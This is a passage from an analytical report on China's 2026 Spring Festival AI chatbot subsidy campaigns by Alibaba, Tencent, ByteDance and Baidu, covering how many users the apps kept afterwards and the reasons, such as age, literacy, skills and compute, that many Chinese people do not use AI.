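If the whole budget went to tea coupons, it would reach 120 million people at one coupon each, or fewer than 6 million at the limit of 21 each. In practice there was less money for tea, because the budget also covered groceries, travel and tickets.

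Alibaba's announced budget of 3 billion yuan seems too small for the results it achieved. Caixin reported that more than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features between 6 and 17 February. AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots, put the number of orders at nearly 200 million, Reuters reported. The budget would cover only 15 yuan per order. Some people probably paid full price for things like eggs and flight tickets. Shops may also have covered part of the discount, or Alibaba may have spent more than it announced.

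On the first day, Qwen took 1 million drink orders within three hours and 10 million within nine. For a few hours, Alibaba could not keep up with demand for the nearly free tea. The app crashed, and the company briefly stopped issuing coupons.

### The red packets of 2014 and 2015

The companies were copying a promotion that had worked before. Tencent launched WeChat Pay in August 2013, and during the 2014 New Year holiday more than 8 million people used it to claim about 40 million red packets. They had to set up the service and link a bank card to get the money. In 2015 Tencent ran the promotion during the gala, and viewers shook their phones to win packets. The lawyer Barbara Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, credits that promotion with helping speed up China's move to mobile payments.

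Pony Ma, Tencent's chief executive, told staff that the aim in 2026 was to repeat that breakthrough. George Chen, a technology analyst in Hong Kong, told Michigan Public that "history is repeating."

There are reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same course as mobile payments. Linking a bank card is a nuisance, but people only do it once, and paying by phone is easier afterwards. A payment service also becomes more useful as more friends and shops join, while a chatbot's usefulness depends little on how many other people have one. Tencent tried to give people a social reason to use Yuanbao by letting them add it to group chats. People who order tea through Qwen probably already have a delivery app that does the job.

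### Results in February

The companies' own figures are impressive but hard to compare. Qwen's 130 million shoppers were equal to nearly one in ten people in China. Many must have been buying through a chatbot for the first time, because Alibaba had added the ordering functions only shortly before the holiday. More than 4 million people aged 60 and over placed orders, according to iTiger's *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*. They made up only about 3% of the shoppers, though more than a fifth of China's population is that old. The campaign did better at reaching people in smaller places, with nearly half of the AI orders coming from county-level towns.

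Tencent reported that Yuanbao had over 50 million daily users and 114 million monthly users. Users entered 3.6 billion lucky draws and completed about 1 billion AI tasks, so they entered draws for money far more often than they used AI.

Baidu announced on 10 February that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since its campaign began, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's report. Quadrupling the 200 million users reported before the holiday would give 800 million, more than the roughly 700 million who use Baidu's app, so Baidu must have been counting from a much lower base, perhaps about 50 million. MoonFox, another tracker, reported that Ernie downloads rose sharply but briefly, and that the app's ranking then fell quickly.

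ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao on the day of the gala. If around 100 million people used the app that day, they averaged about 19 interactions each. A user could easily reach that number by making an avatar, changing it a few times and entering some draws.

Outside trackers all saw surges, but not of the same size:

| Daily users | Early February (AICPB) | Peak (AICPB) | 7 February (QuestMobile) |
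|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 25 million | over 100 million | 78.7 million |
| Qwen | under 10 million | 30 million | 73.5 million |
| Yuanbao | 20 million | 50 million | – |

(Michigan Public credits QuestMobile with the Qwen figure for 7 February. Caixin gives the Doubao figure alongside it, so it most likely comes from the same source.)

QuestMobile counted 78.7 million daily Doubao users on 7 February, which is not comparable with the separate count of over 100 million at the gala. AICPB's own series shows Doubao growing about fourfold. Michigan Public gives a later figure of more than 144 million, which would be a rise of 83% from 7 February if it also came from QuestMobile.

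The disagreement matters most for Qwen. AICPB found that Qwen kept its users best, falling from a peak of 30 million on New Year's Eve to 22 million five days later. But QuestMobile had recorded more than twice that peak in the first days of the tea coupons. Qwen's decline looks small in AICPB's data partly because AICPB never recorded such a high peak.

### Who stayed

Qwen went from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million once the campaign ended. It passed 200 million again in June but dropped to 177 million in July (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App月报*). The figures through June come from *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a Beijing newspaper article that used data from the tracker Xsignal, whose counts for Doubao include the website as well as the app.

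How much of the February gain Qwen kept depends on what is counted and where the count starts:

| Qwen's users | January | February | Later | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly (Xsignal) | 72 million | 322 million | 177 million in July | 42% |
| Daily, from the 7 February count (QuestMobile) | 5.7 million | 73.5 million | 29 million on 30 September | 34% |
| Daily, from the February level (QuestMobile) | 5.7 million | 38 million | 29 million on 30 September | 72% |

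The January and February levels in the last row come from *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), a note by the investment bank Nomura (野村). The September count is from 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*.

These are net figures. Some people using Qwen in July had probably never claimed a coupon, and some who claimed one had left and come back. Qwen was also new and already growing, so it would have gained users without the campaign. Alibaba spent about 130 yuan ($19) for each additional daily user it still had in September. Because the campaign didn't bring in all of those users, the cost for each one it did bring in was higher.

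Quarterly averages can make the aftermath look better than it was. 网易's *春节流量狂欢退潮，头部大模型下载量普遍下滑，“AI+电商”成新增长极* (2026), a ranking based on QuestMobile's data, reported that Qwen's downloads fell 61% in the second quarter while its monthly users rose 13.7%, and cited this as a sign that some newcomers had stayed. But the first-quarter average is lowered by January, which came before the coupons. Averaged the same way, Xsignal's figures show about 190 million monthly users in both quarters, despite a loss of more than 130 million after February.

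Tencent's subsidies had less lasting effect. In June, Yuanbao had 79 million monthly users by Xsignal's count, almost 40% fewer than in February. Ant announced that Afu had passed 100 million users over the holiday, but the app averaged 25 million monthly users in the second quarter, according to the QuestMobile ranking. Ant's figure is presumably the total number of people who had ever signed up.

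Doubao's monthly users averaged 302 million in the first quarter and nearly 370 million in the second by QuestMobile's count, and reached 419 million in September. On 30 September it had 181 million daily users. ByteDance's own count may be higher, since TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) had put daily users above 200 million a week earlier. Chen Yan, QuestMobile's research director, said the red packets brought a typical "pulse" of new users and put Doubao's seven-day retention, the share of users who come back after a week, at around 60%.

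### What they did without the discounts

Qwen kept a lot of people, but they do not use it much. In September its users opened the app fewer than 20 times each, compared with 72.0 times for Doubao, 65.9 for DeepSeek and 38.7 for Yuanbao, according to 李 (2026), in *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*. Multiplying by monthly users gives the scale of the difference:

Doubao: 419 million × 72 ≈ 30 billion uses

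Qwen: 158 million × 20 ≈ 3.2 billion uses at most

Doubao had less than three times as many users as Qwen but more than nine times as much use. If 30 September was a typical day, the average Doubao user opened the app on about 13 days that month, and the average Qwen user on five or six.

Qwen's use had also fallen a long way since the holiday. Users gave the command "Qwen help me" 5 billion times between 6 and 17 February. This is not directly comparable with the 3.2 billion uses in September, because one visit can include several commands, but those 12 days probably involved more activity than the whole of September.

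Yuanbao lost far more of its users than Qwen did, but those who stayed open it about twice as often as Qwen's users open Qwen. Yuanbao's cash draws may have attracted many people who had no interest in a chatbot and left as soon as the draws ended, whereas some of the people who came to Qwen for the tea kept it for occasional errands.

The trackers' published figures do not show how many people still buy things through Qwen at full price. Alibaba fully connected the app to its Taobao marketplace for the "618" sales in June, and added virtual fitting and help finding discounts. Monthly users of a shopping app from its rival JD.com more than tripled that quarter. But 618 is a discount festival, so its results can't show what people will do without discounts, which is the question The Star raised. In June about a fifth of Doubao's users asked it about phones, which suggests that AI has a role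 in giving shopping advice, wherever people end up buying.

Payment figures from February suggest that many purchases were one-offs. Ant reported that Alipay's AI payment service had passed 100 million users and handled more than 120 million transactions during the month, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026). That is about 1.2 payments per user. Li Hao, the delivery driver who tried Qwen for the free tea, told Michigan Public, "After that, I didn't use it again."

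The newcomers may have lowered average use across the market. 艾瑞咨询's *2026H1中国移动互联网流量半年报告* (2026), a report by iResearch, put the number of AI users in June at 831 million, 62% more than a year earlier, while time per device fell 19%. If the earlier users kept their habits, the new ones spent about half as much time with AI as they did:

(1.62 × 0.81 − 1) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 50%

iResearch itself thinks people had moved on from trying AI out of curiosity to using it more rationally. QuestMobile disagrees about the direction, at least for native apps, where it found that uses per person rose 59% in the year to September. The two trackers probably count different products.

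### Money, television and new models

Qwen provides the clearest evidence that money alone can attract users. Its daily users jumped from 7 million to 58 million on 6 February, the day the coupons appeared and ten days before the gala. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) indicates that Qwen's new model, Qwen3.5-Plus, came out nearer the gala, so it can hardly explain the jump. The coupons got tens of millions of people to try Qwen in a day, but getting people to use it habitually is much harder.

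The effect of the gala is harder to isolate. Doubao's daily users peaked on the night of the broadcast, and DianDian, another tracker, also counted 100 million that day. But Doubao was also giving away cash and drones, and ByteDance had just released Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0, a video generator good enough that Hollywood studios sent legal letters. People may have opened the app to win a prize, to see what the hosts were talking about, or to make a video.

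Later releases give some idea of how much a new model can increase user numbers without a holiday. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Kimi's monthly users rose 62% that month to 42 million, while 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost users. Moonshot had to stop selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. DeepSeek's preview of its V4 model, released in April, had a weaker effect. DeepSeek's monthly users reached their high for the half-year and then fell back to around 165 million.

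DeepSeek came closest to running no holiday campaign. Its monthly users fell from 145 million in September 2025 to about 127 million in the second quarter of 2026, while Doubao and Qwen grew sharply. This suggests that being available wasn't enough for a big chatbot to gain users that winter. The comparison is imperfect because the campaigns may have drawn people away from DeepSeek, which would make the campaigns look more effective than they were.

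Larger subsidies did not consistently bring more lasting users. Doubao had no announced coupon budget but gained and kept the most users, though it also started with the most and could draw more from Douyin. Qwen and Yuanbao both spent heavily, but Qwen gained far more users and kept a larger share of them. Paying people to complete a useful task seems to have worked better than holding a lottery, but two apps are too few to establish that.

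### New users, or the same people in more apps

The companies wanted users for their own apps, but Billman's argument is about how many people in China use AI at all. The coupon that brought Li Hao to Qwen did not increase that number.

QuestMobile's total for native AI apps counts each person once. It was 287 million in September 2025, 499 million in May 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026), and 546 million in September 2026. The average monthly gains were:

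May to September 2025: about 4.5 million

September 2025 to May 2026: about 26.5 million

May to September 2026: about 12 million

Growth was therefore much faster in the eight months that include the holiday than before or after them. Qwen's relaunch and several new models also came in those months, so the subsidies explain only part of the growth. Still, this is good evidence that something brought new users to these apps that winter and that most of them stayed for months.

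Daily figures from the start of the tea campaign also support this. Qwen gained more than 65 million daily users in two days, while Doubao fell only from about 81 million to 78.7 million. Few people can have switched from Doubao to Qwen that weekend. Most of Qwen's new users were either using both apps, like Li, or had not been using Doubao at the time.

However, many people who were new to native apps had already used AI. QuestMobile counted 706 million users of AI inside other apps in September 2025 and 639 million a year later. If the categories match, that audience shrank by 67 million while native apps gained 259 million users. QuestMobile describes this as a migration towards stand-alone apps. Someone who used to read AI summaries in a search app and now asks Doubao may be using AI more deliberately, but was already a user by the broadest count.

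The subsidies probably brought in some new AI users, though nobody knows how many. CNNIC's total for mid-2026 may be partly a projection from the year before, so it may not be a reliable check.

### Did the campaigns serve state policy?

The companies' stated aims were commercial. Asia Society reported that Alibaba wanted to finish linking Qwen to its other businesses by mid-year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Alibaba wants Qwen to become an app for everything, where people start whatever they do online. Baidu, whose search business is under threat from chatbots, wanted people to ask its AI instead of searching. Tencent wanted to repeat its success with WeChat Pay.

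These aims overlapped with the support for intelligent assistants in the AI Plus Opinions. On 11 February, during the giveaways, the State Council devoted its first study session of the year to AI Plus. According to Kreab, Premier Li Qiang said at the session that AI phones, computers and glasses were already entering people's homes.

The gala was a more direct form of support. Zhang (2026), in *Spring Festival Gala Centers High-Tech Again*, regards the programme as a guide to the Party's priorities for the year, and notes that the hosts promoted AI throughout and urged viewers to spend more. ByteDance's campaign almost certainly needed official approval to appear on the state broadcaster's biggest show. That approval does not mean that officials planned the giveaways, and Alibaba had launched its coupons five days before the State Council's session.

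Two days after that session, on 13 February, the State Administration for Market Regulation summoned seven platforms: Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, the delivery company Meituan, and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's delivery service. It told them to obey the laws on pricing and unfair competition, "further standardize" their promotions and end cutthroat competition (China Daily, 2026). The same day, it issued antitrust guidelines that list selling below cost among eight high-risk practices (Caixin, *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices*, 2026).

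The regulator's concern was "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that companies exhaust themselves without getting ahead. The Wire China reported that officials feared AI could become another industry where rich companies drive prices down. But the list of companies suggests that officials were at least as worried about food delivery. The regulator had summoned Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Ele.me in July 2025 over subsidies for fast delivery, according to Caixin's *Chinese Regulators Demand Tech Giants End ‘Instant Retail’ Subsidy War* (2025). Seven months later, Alibaba was subsidising delivered drinks again, this time through a chatbot, with much the same effect on prices for tea shops and rival delivery companies.

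The intervention did not visibly shorten the campaigns. Tencent's ended on 17 February as planned, and Alibaba's ended the same day, five days later than first planned. Doubao gave away its prizes on state television three days after the regulator summoned its sister company Douyin.

The government wanted more people to use AI but did not want a price war, as the planning agency had made clear in a warning the previous August. The giveaways served the first aim but worked against the second. Officials could tolerate a short holiday promotion more easily than permanent subsidies, and they kept pressing the companies. Jiang reported in *As 618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce giants over price-war tactics* that the regulator summoned Alibaba, JD.com, Douyin and others again in June over their marketing for the 618 sales.

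By then the companies were looking for revenue. 月狐数据's *2026年Q2移动互联网 行业数据研究报告* (2026) reported that ByteDance began charging for some Doubao features in the second quarter. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reported that by November, Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work had more than 8 million. WorkBuddy was earning at a rate of over $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) a year, more than Alibaba had set aside for the whole holiday.

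## Who does not use AI, and why

A coupon inside a phone app can only reach people who are online and know how to install the app. At the end of 2025, one person in five in China was not online at all. CNNIC's figures divide the population like this:

| | People | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 279 million | 19.9% |
| Online, but had not used generative AI in the past half-year | 523 million | 37.3% |
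| Used generative AI | 602 million | 42.8% |

About 65% of the people who did not use AI were already online. Another 63 million were children under six, who are too young to be likely users.

Billman attributes non-use more to demand than to supply, but neither may explain why a pensioner who cannot read well enough to type a question does not use AI. Many people are in this position.

### Use by age

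CNNIC publishes the ages of internet users and the ages of AI users, but not the share of each age group that uses AI. Dividing one by the other gives that share. For people in their twenties:

(21.3% × 602 million AI users) ÷ (12.8% × 1,125 million internet users) ≈ 128 million ÷ 144 million ≈ 89%

The same steps for the other groups give:

| Age | Internet users | AI users | Share of internet users who use AI | Online without AI |
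|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 19 | 204 million | 159 million | 78% | 45 million |
| 20 to 29 | 144 million | 128 million | 89% | 16 million |
| 30 to 39 | 208 million | 132 million | 64% | 76 million |
| 40 to 49 | 181 million | 91 million | 50% | 90 million |
| 50 to 59 | 214 million | 61 million | 28% | 153 million |
| 60 and over | 173 million | 31 million | 18% | 143 million |

Elsewhere in its report, CNNIC gives the number of AI users aged 60 and over as 30.9 million, which matches the last row. The figure for children is the least certain. If a fifth of the young people CNNIC counted as users were not users, the true share would be about 62%.

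People aged 50 and over make up 57% of China's internet users who do not use AI. Nearly everyone in their twenties already uses it. If internet users aged 50 and over used AI at the same rate as those in their forties, China would gain about 103 million users and the national rate would pass 50%. If every age group matched people in their twenties, the national rate would be about 71%, barely above the State Council's 70% target (if that target is a share of people). Describing China as a country that has not taken to AI is therefore a little misleading, because the shortfall is mostly among older people.

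AI use was already growing quickly among older people before the Spring Festival subsidies. The number of users aged 40 and over rose from about 131 million in June 2025 to 182 million in December, accounting for 52 million of the 87 million new users in those six months. The number of users under 40 grew by only 9%. This is evidence against the idea that the remaining consumers needed subsidies to start using AI, although the older people who adopted it in 2025 were presumably the easiest to persuade.

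The United States has a similar pattern with a gentler slope. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, two months after CNNIC's figures:

| China, share of internet users | | United States, share of all adults | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 89% | 18 to 29 | 66% |
| 30 to 49 | 57% | 30 to 49 | 61% |
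| 50 to 59 | 28% | 50 to 64 | 42% |
| 60 and over | 18% | 65 and over | 23% |

The American respondents reported whether they ever use chatbots, while CNNIC's reported whether they had used any generative AI, including image and video tools, in the past six months. The Chinese column also leaves out people who are offline. Including them lowers the rate for people aged 60 and over to about one in ten, but even if a tenth of people in their twenties were offline, about 80% of that age group would be using AI. The difference in wording would need to have a very large effect to put young Americans ahead.

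For all adults together, the comparison goes the other way. China had about 443 million AI users aged 20 and over. Supposing that all 216 million offline people aged six and over are adults:

443 million ÷ (921 million online + 216 million offline) ≈ 39%

The American figure is 49%. The gap of about ten points comes entirely from people over 30, especially those over 50. Age alone doesn't explain the gap, because older Americans are about twice as likely as older Chinese people to use chatbots.

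Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows how quickly AI use among older people can change. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who use chatbots rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, though the wording of the question changed in between. Among Chinese internet users aged 60 and over, the rate of use rose by 4.5 points in the second half of 2025.

### Why people stay offline

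CNNIC asks offline people aged six and over for their reasons, and they can give more than one:

| Reason | Share of offline people aged six and over |
|---|---|
| Do not understand computers or the internet | 47.9% |
| Limited literacy, such as not knowing pinyin | 30.2% |
| No computer or other device | 19.5% |
| Too old or too young | 19.2% |
| No need or no interest | 14.0% |
| Physical difficulty | 7.8% |

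(Pinyin is the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, which many people use to type.)

Lack of interest comes fifth and applies to about 30 million people, or 4% of everyone aged six and over who does not use AI. Most of the reasons concern ability. They are reasons for staying off the internet rather than avoiding chatbots, but they are the best direct evidence about this group.

If all 216 million people who are offline came online and used AI at the same rate as internet users their age (18% of those aged 60 and over, 60% of everyone younger), China would have about 81 million more AI users, raising adoption by nearly six percentage points. The real effect of being offline is almost certainly smaller, because a 45-year-old who has never managed to use the internet is unlikely to take to Doubao as readily as the average 45-year-old who is online.

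CNNIC suggests that devices with AI that handles speech and images could help older people, disabled people and those with little schooling to get online. If so, the 30.2% may partly reflect a lack of suitable products as well as low literacy, since people who can't type can still talk. CNNIC is expressing a hope here, not reporting measured results.

When asked what would bring them online, offline people most often mention easier contact with family (23.3%), useful information (20.9%) and devices they can use easily (19.3%). Fewer mention free training (17.6%) or easier shopping (17.0%), which is the closest option on the list to what Qwen was offering in February.

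### Schooling, town and country

Rural areas have only a third of the population but about half of the people who are offline. CNNIC's rates for town and country imply that about 138 million offline people live in rural areas and 142 million in towns and cities. The network is no longer the main obstacle. Every township and 95% of villages have 5G, and the cost of fixed and mobile broadband has fallen over ten years from 17.9% to 2.6% of rural disposable income.

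Rural internet users are also less likely to have digital skills. CNNIC asks internet users about 11 skills, from copying and pasting to writing a program. In towns and cities, 57.8% are proficient in at least one, compared with 33.2% in the countryside. The gap between age groups is even wider, at 80.3% for people in their twenties and 20.3% for those aged 60 and over. The shares of those two groups who use AI are close to these figures, at 89% and 18%. Skill and AI use could both result from something else, such as having an office job or being at university, so the similarity doesn't prove that a lack of skill keeps people from using AI.

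Most AI users rely on an app, but only 69.7% of internet users have at least a basic ability to find, download, install and set up software. The other 30.3%, about 341 million people, are at a disadvantage. Some of them surely use AI anyway, because someone else installed Doubao for them or their phone came with an assistant. But the group is large enough that it could include more than half of the internet users who don't use AI.

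The evidence on schooling is harder to interpret. People with a college education make up 38.6% of AI users, and probably about half of adult ones. Their share of all AI users was 37.5% in June 2025, according to Newsgd, so users did not become less educated as AI spread to older people. CNNIC puts the number of AI users with secondary schooling or less at 370 million. The rate of use among people with that level of schooling rose by 7.1 points in six months, compared with about 7.6 points for all internet users, so the gap did not close.

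CNNIC does not break down internet users by schooling, so the method used above for age does not work here. The schooling figures for AI users are also hard to interpret, because many of the 76 million with primary schooling or less are presumably still at primary school. The figures by occupation are clearer. Students make up 30.1% of AI users. Farm workers, rural migrants and factory workers together make up 5.5%, or about 33 million people, and China has far more such workers than that. The figures do not show whether those who don't use AI lack the skill, the time or a reason to use a chatbot.

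### Online without AI

The 523 million people in this group matter most for Billman's claim because they have internet access and could choose to use a free chatbot. CNNIC publishes people's reasons for being offline, but not this group's reasons for not using AI. Two international surveys asked non-users in China why they don't use it, but neither reached many typical non-users.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), in *令和8年版 情報通信白書*, its annual white paper, reports the same survey in China, the United States, Germany and Japan, for ages 15 to 69. In China 93.6% had used generative AI at some time, compared with 75.6% in the United States. Those who had never used AI to generate text gave these reasons, among others:

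| Reason | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know how to use it | 32.9% | 18.5% |
| Doubt its quality | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| No need for it in life or work | 24.7% | 47.7% |
| No suitable set-up for using it | 23.3% | 11.6% |
| Too expensive | 20.5% | 6.9% |
| Worried about leaks or security | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| No attractive service | 9.6% | 10.6% |

The published percentages imply 624 respondents in China, 104 from each of six age groups, of whom 73 had never used text AI. With so few people, the 32.9% could easily be off by 11 percentage points. The respondents were also unusually likely to use AI. Among those in their sixties, 86.5% had used it, compared with 18% of internet users aged 60 and over by CNNIC's count. The survey asked about any past use while CNNIC counted only use within half a year, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The 73 are therefore non-users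 from a group that is very comfortable with technology, and they may have little in common with a 58-year-old in a county town.

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports an online poll that the public relations firm ran in October 2025, with about 1,000 people in each of five countries. Among people who used AI less than once a month, 43% in China and 70% in the United States gave reasons to do with trust, while 15% in China and 12% in the United States felt uncomfortable with the technology or did not know where to start. The third category, "motivation and access", covered 40% in China and 55% in the United States. It would be the most useful one for testing Billman's claim, but it combines "not interested", which is weak demand, with "no opportunity to use AI", which could well be short supply, so the results can't separate the two.

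Still, both surveys suggest that Chinese non-users are less likely than American ones to say that they have no use for AI. In the Japanese ministry's survey, the difference on that question is too large to be chance, even with 73 people. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 60% of non-users in the United States named lack of interest as a major reason, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year. These results make low demand a less likely explanation for why China is behind the United States.

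General attitudes toward AI don't explain non-use well either. Edelman found that 87% of people in China trust AI and 54% embrace its growing use, compared with 32% and 17% in the United States. Trust in China barely changes with age, at 88% for people under 35 and 86% for those aged 55 and over, but use falls steeply. Distrust therefore probably doesn't explain the age gap in use, though older people who answer online polls may trust technology more than others their age. In the United States, people under 30 use AI the most, yet Pew Research Center found that they are also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

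None of this evidence shows how many of the 523 million non-users would use AI if they knew how, or how many have considered it and decided against it. It remains plausible that many of them don't want to use it. The evidence that people lack the skills is somewhat better, because CNNIC measured those skills in a large national survey, but nobody has tested whether teaching people to install an app leads them to use AI.

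### Computing power

The supply-side cause that gets the most attention is the shortage of processors. The Wire China quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution marvelling that Chinese developers keep pace despite having "much less compute". His remark is about the quality of the models and does not show that the shortage has reduced the number of users.

A shortage of processors would reduce adoption if people tried to use AI and could not, which has happened a few times. Qwen crashed in February, but only for hours, and the flood of tea orders may have overwhelmed other systems as well as its processors. Moonshot turning away paying customers for Kimi in July is better evidence, but those people could use Doubao instead. Even if the shortage had kept another 42 million people, as many as use Kimi each month, from using any AI, it would have lowered the national rate by only three percentage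 points.

Doubao more than doubled its monthly users in the year to September 2026, under the same export controls and chip shortage as other Chinese AI services. Capacity also grew, with Chinese models processing over 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by June 2025, more than 300 times as many as a year and a half earlier, according to CNNIC. An official report released in Wuzhen in November 2026 put the daily total at 140 trillion.

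The adoption rate also depends little on computing power, because anyone who asks one question in six months counts as a user. Serving 100 million people who each ask a few questions a month takes far less hardware than serving a few million who have agents working all day. If the shortage matters, its first effects should be less use per person, slower answers, weaker free models and limits on video or agents. It might then put some people off AI altogether. This reasoning is plausible, but no figures connect the shortage to the number of people who use AI.

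### Foreign services and approval rules

People in mainland China can't sign up for ChatGPT normally, and some may be unimpressed by the alternatives. China Daily (2025) reported a CNNIC finding that more than 90% of users choose domestic models first. This is weak evidence that the lack of foreign services doesn't matter, because CNNIC surveyed people who already used AI in a country where foreign products are hard to get. The survey would have missed anyone holding out for ChatGPT.

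Young people are probably the most likely to want a foreign chatbot, but only 16 million internet users in their twenties do not use AI. If all of them started using it because ChatGPT became available, the national adoption rate would rise by about one percentage point. Older people might like ChatGPT too, but those who have never opened Doubao seem unlikely to be eager for an American equivalent. Foreign competition could also have improved the Chinese apps, which might have attracted more people of all ages, but the size of that effect is unknown.

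Chinese companies also need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the public. By the end of 2025 it had approved 748 services, 446 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 435 apps and functions built on approved models, according to CNNIC. New approvals rose 87.4% from about 238 in 2024.

With 748 services available, a shortage of products is unlikely to have kept many people from using AI. The total leaves out products that the regulator rejected or delayed, or that companies never submitted, so it doesn't measure what was lost because of the rules. The rules may have contributed to a late start, since Doubao came out nine months after ChatGPT. They may also make chatbots less useful by forcing them to avoid sensitive subjects. But adoption more than doubled in 2025 with the approval system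 in place, so any slowing effect was weak that year.

### Price and willingness to pay

The main chatbots are free for ordinary use, so price can't stop many people from trying them. Yet a fifth of the Chinese non-users in the Japanese ministry's survey, only 15 people, called AI too expensive, three times the American share. They may have been thinking of a better phone or a paid plan, or may not have known that Doubao is free.

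Among people who do use AI, the ministry found that 35.6% in China gave its low price as a reason, the smallest share in any of the four countries, while 62.0% said it saved time. This suggests that not all of them would stop using AI if they had to pay. ByteDance began charging for some Doubao features in the second quarter of 2026 but kept the basic chatbot free. Doubao grew afterwards, so the paid tier did not stop people from joining, but the effect of charging all users is unknown.

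Unwillingness to pay could still limit adoption later if companies can no longer afford to run free chatbots. Chan told The Wire China that the companies will have to earn enough to cover their costs, and wondered whether they might eventually find they "can't keep up". They might then ration free use or spend less on finding new users, which would probably most affect people who have not yet started using AI. Up to the autumn of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had other businesses large enough to pay for the free service, and native AI apps were still gaining users.
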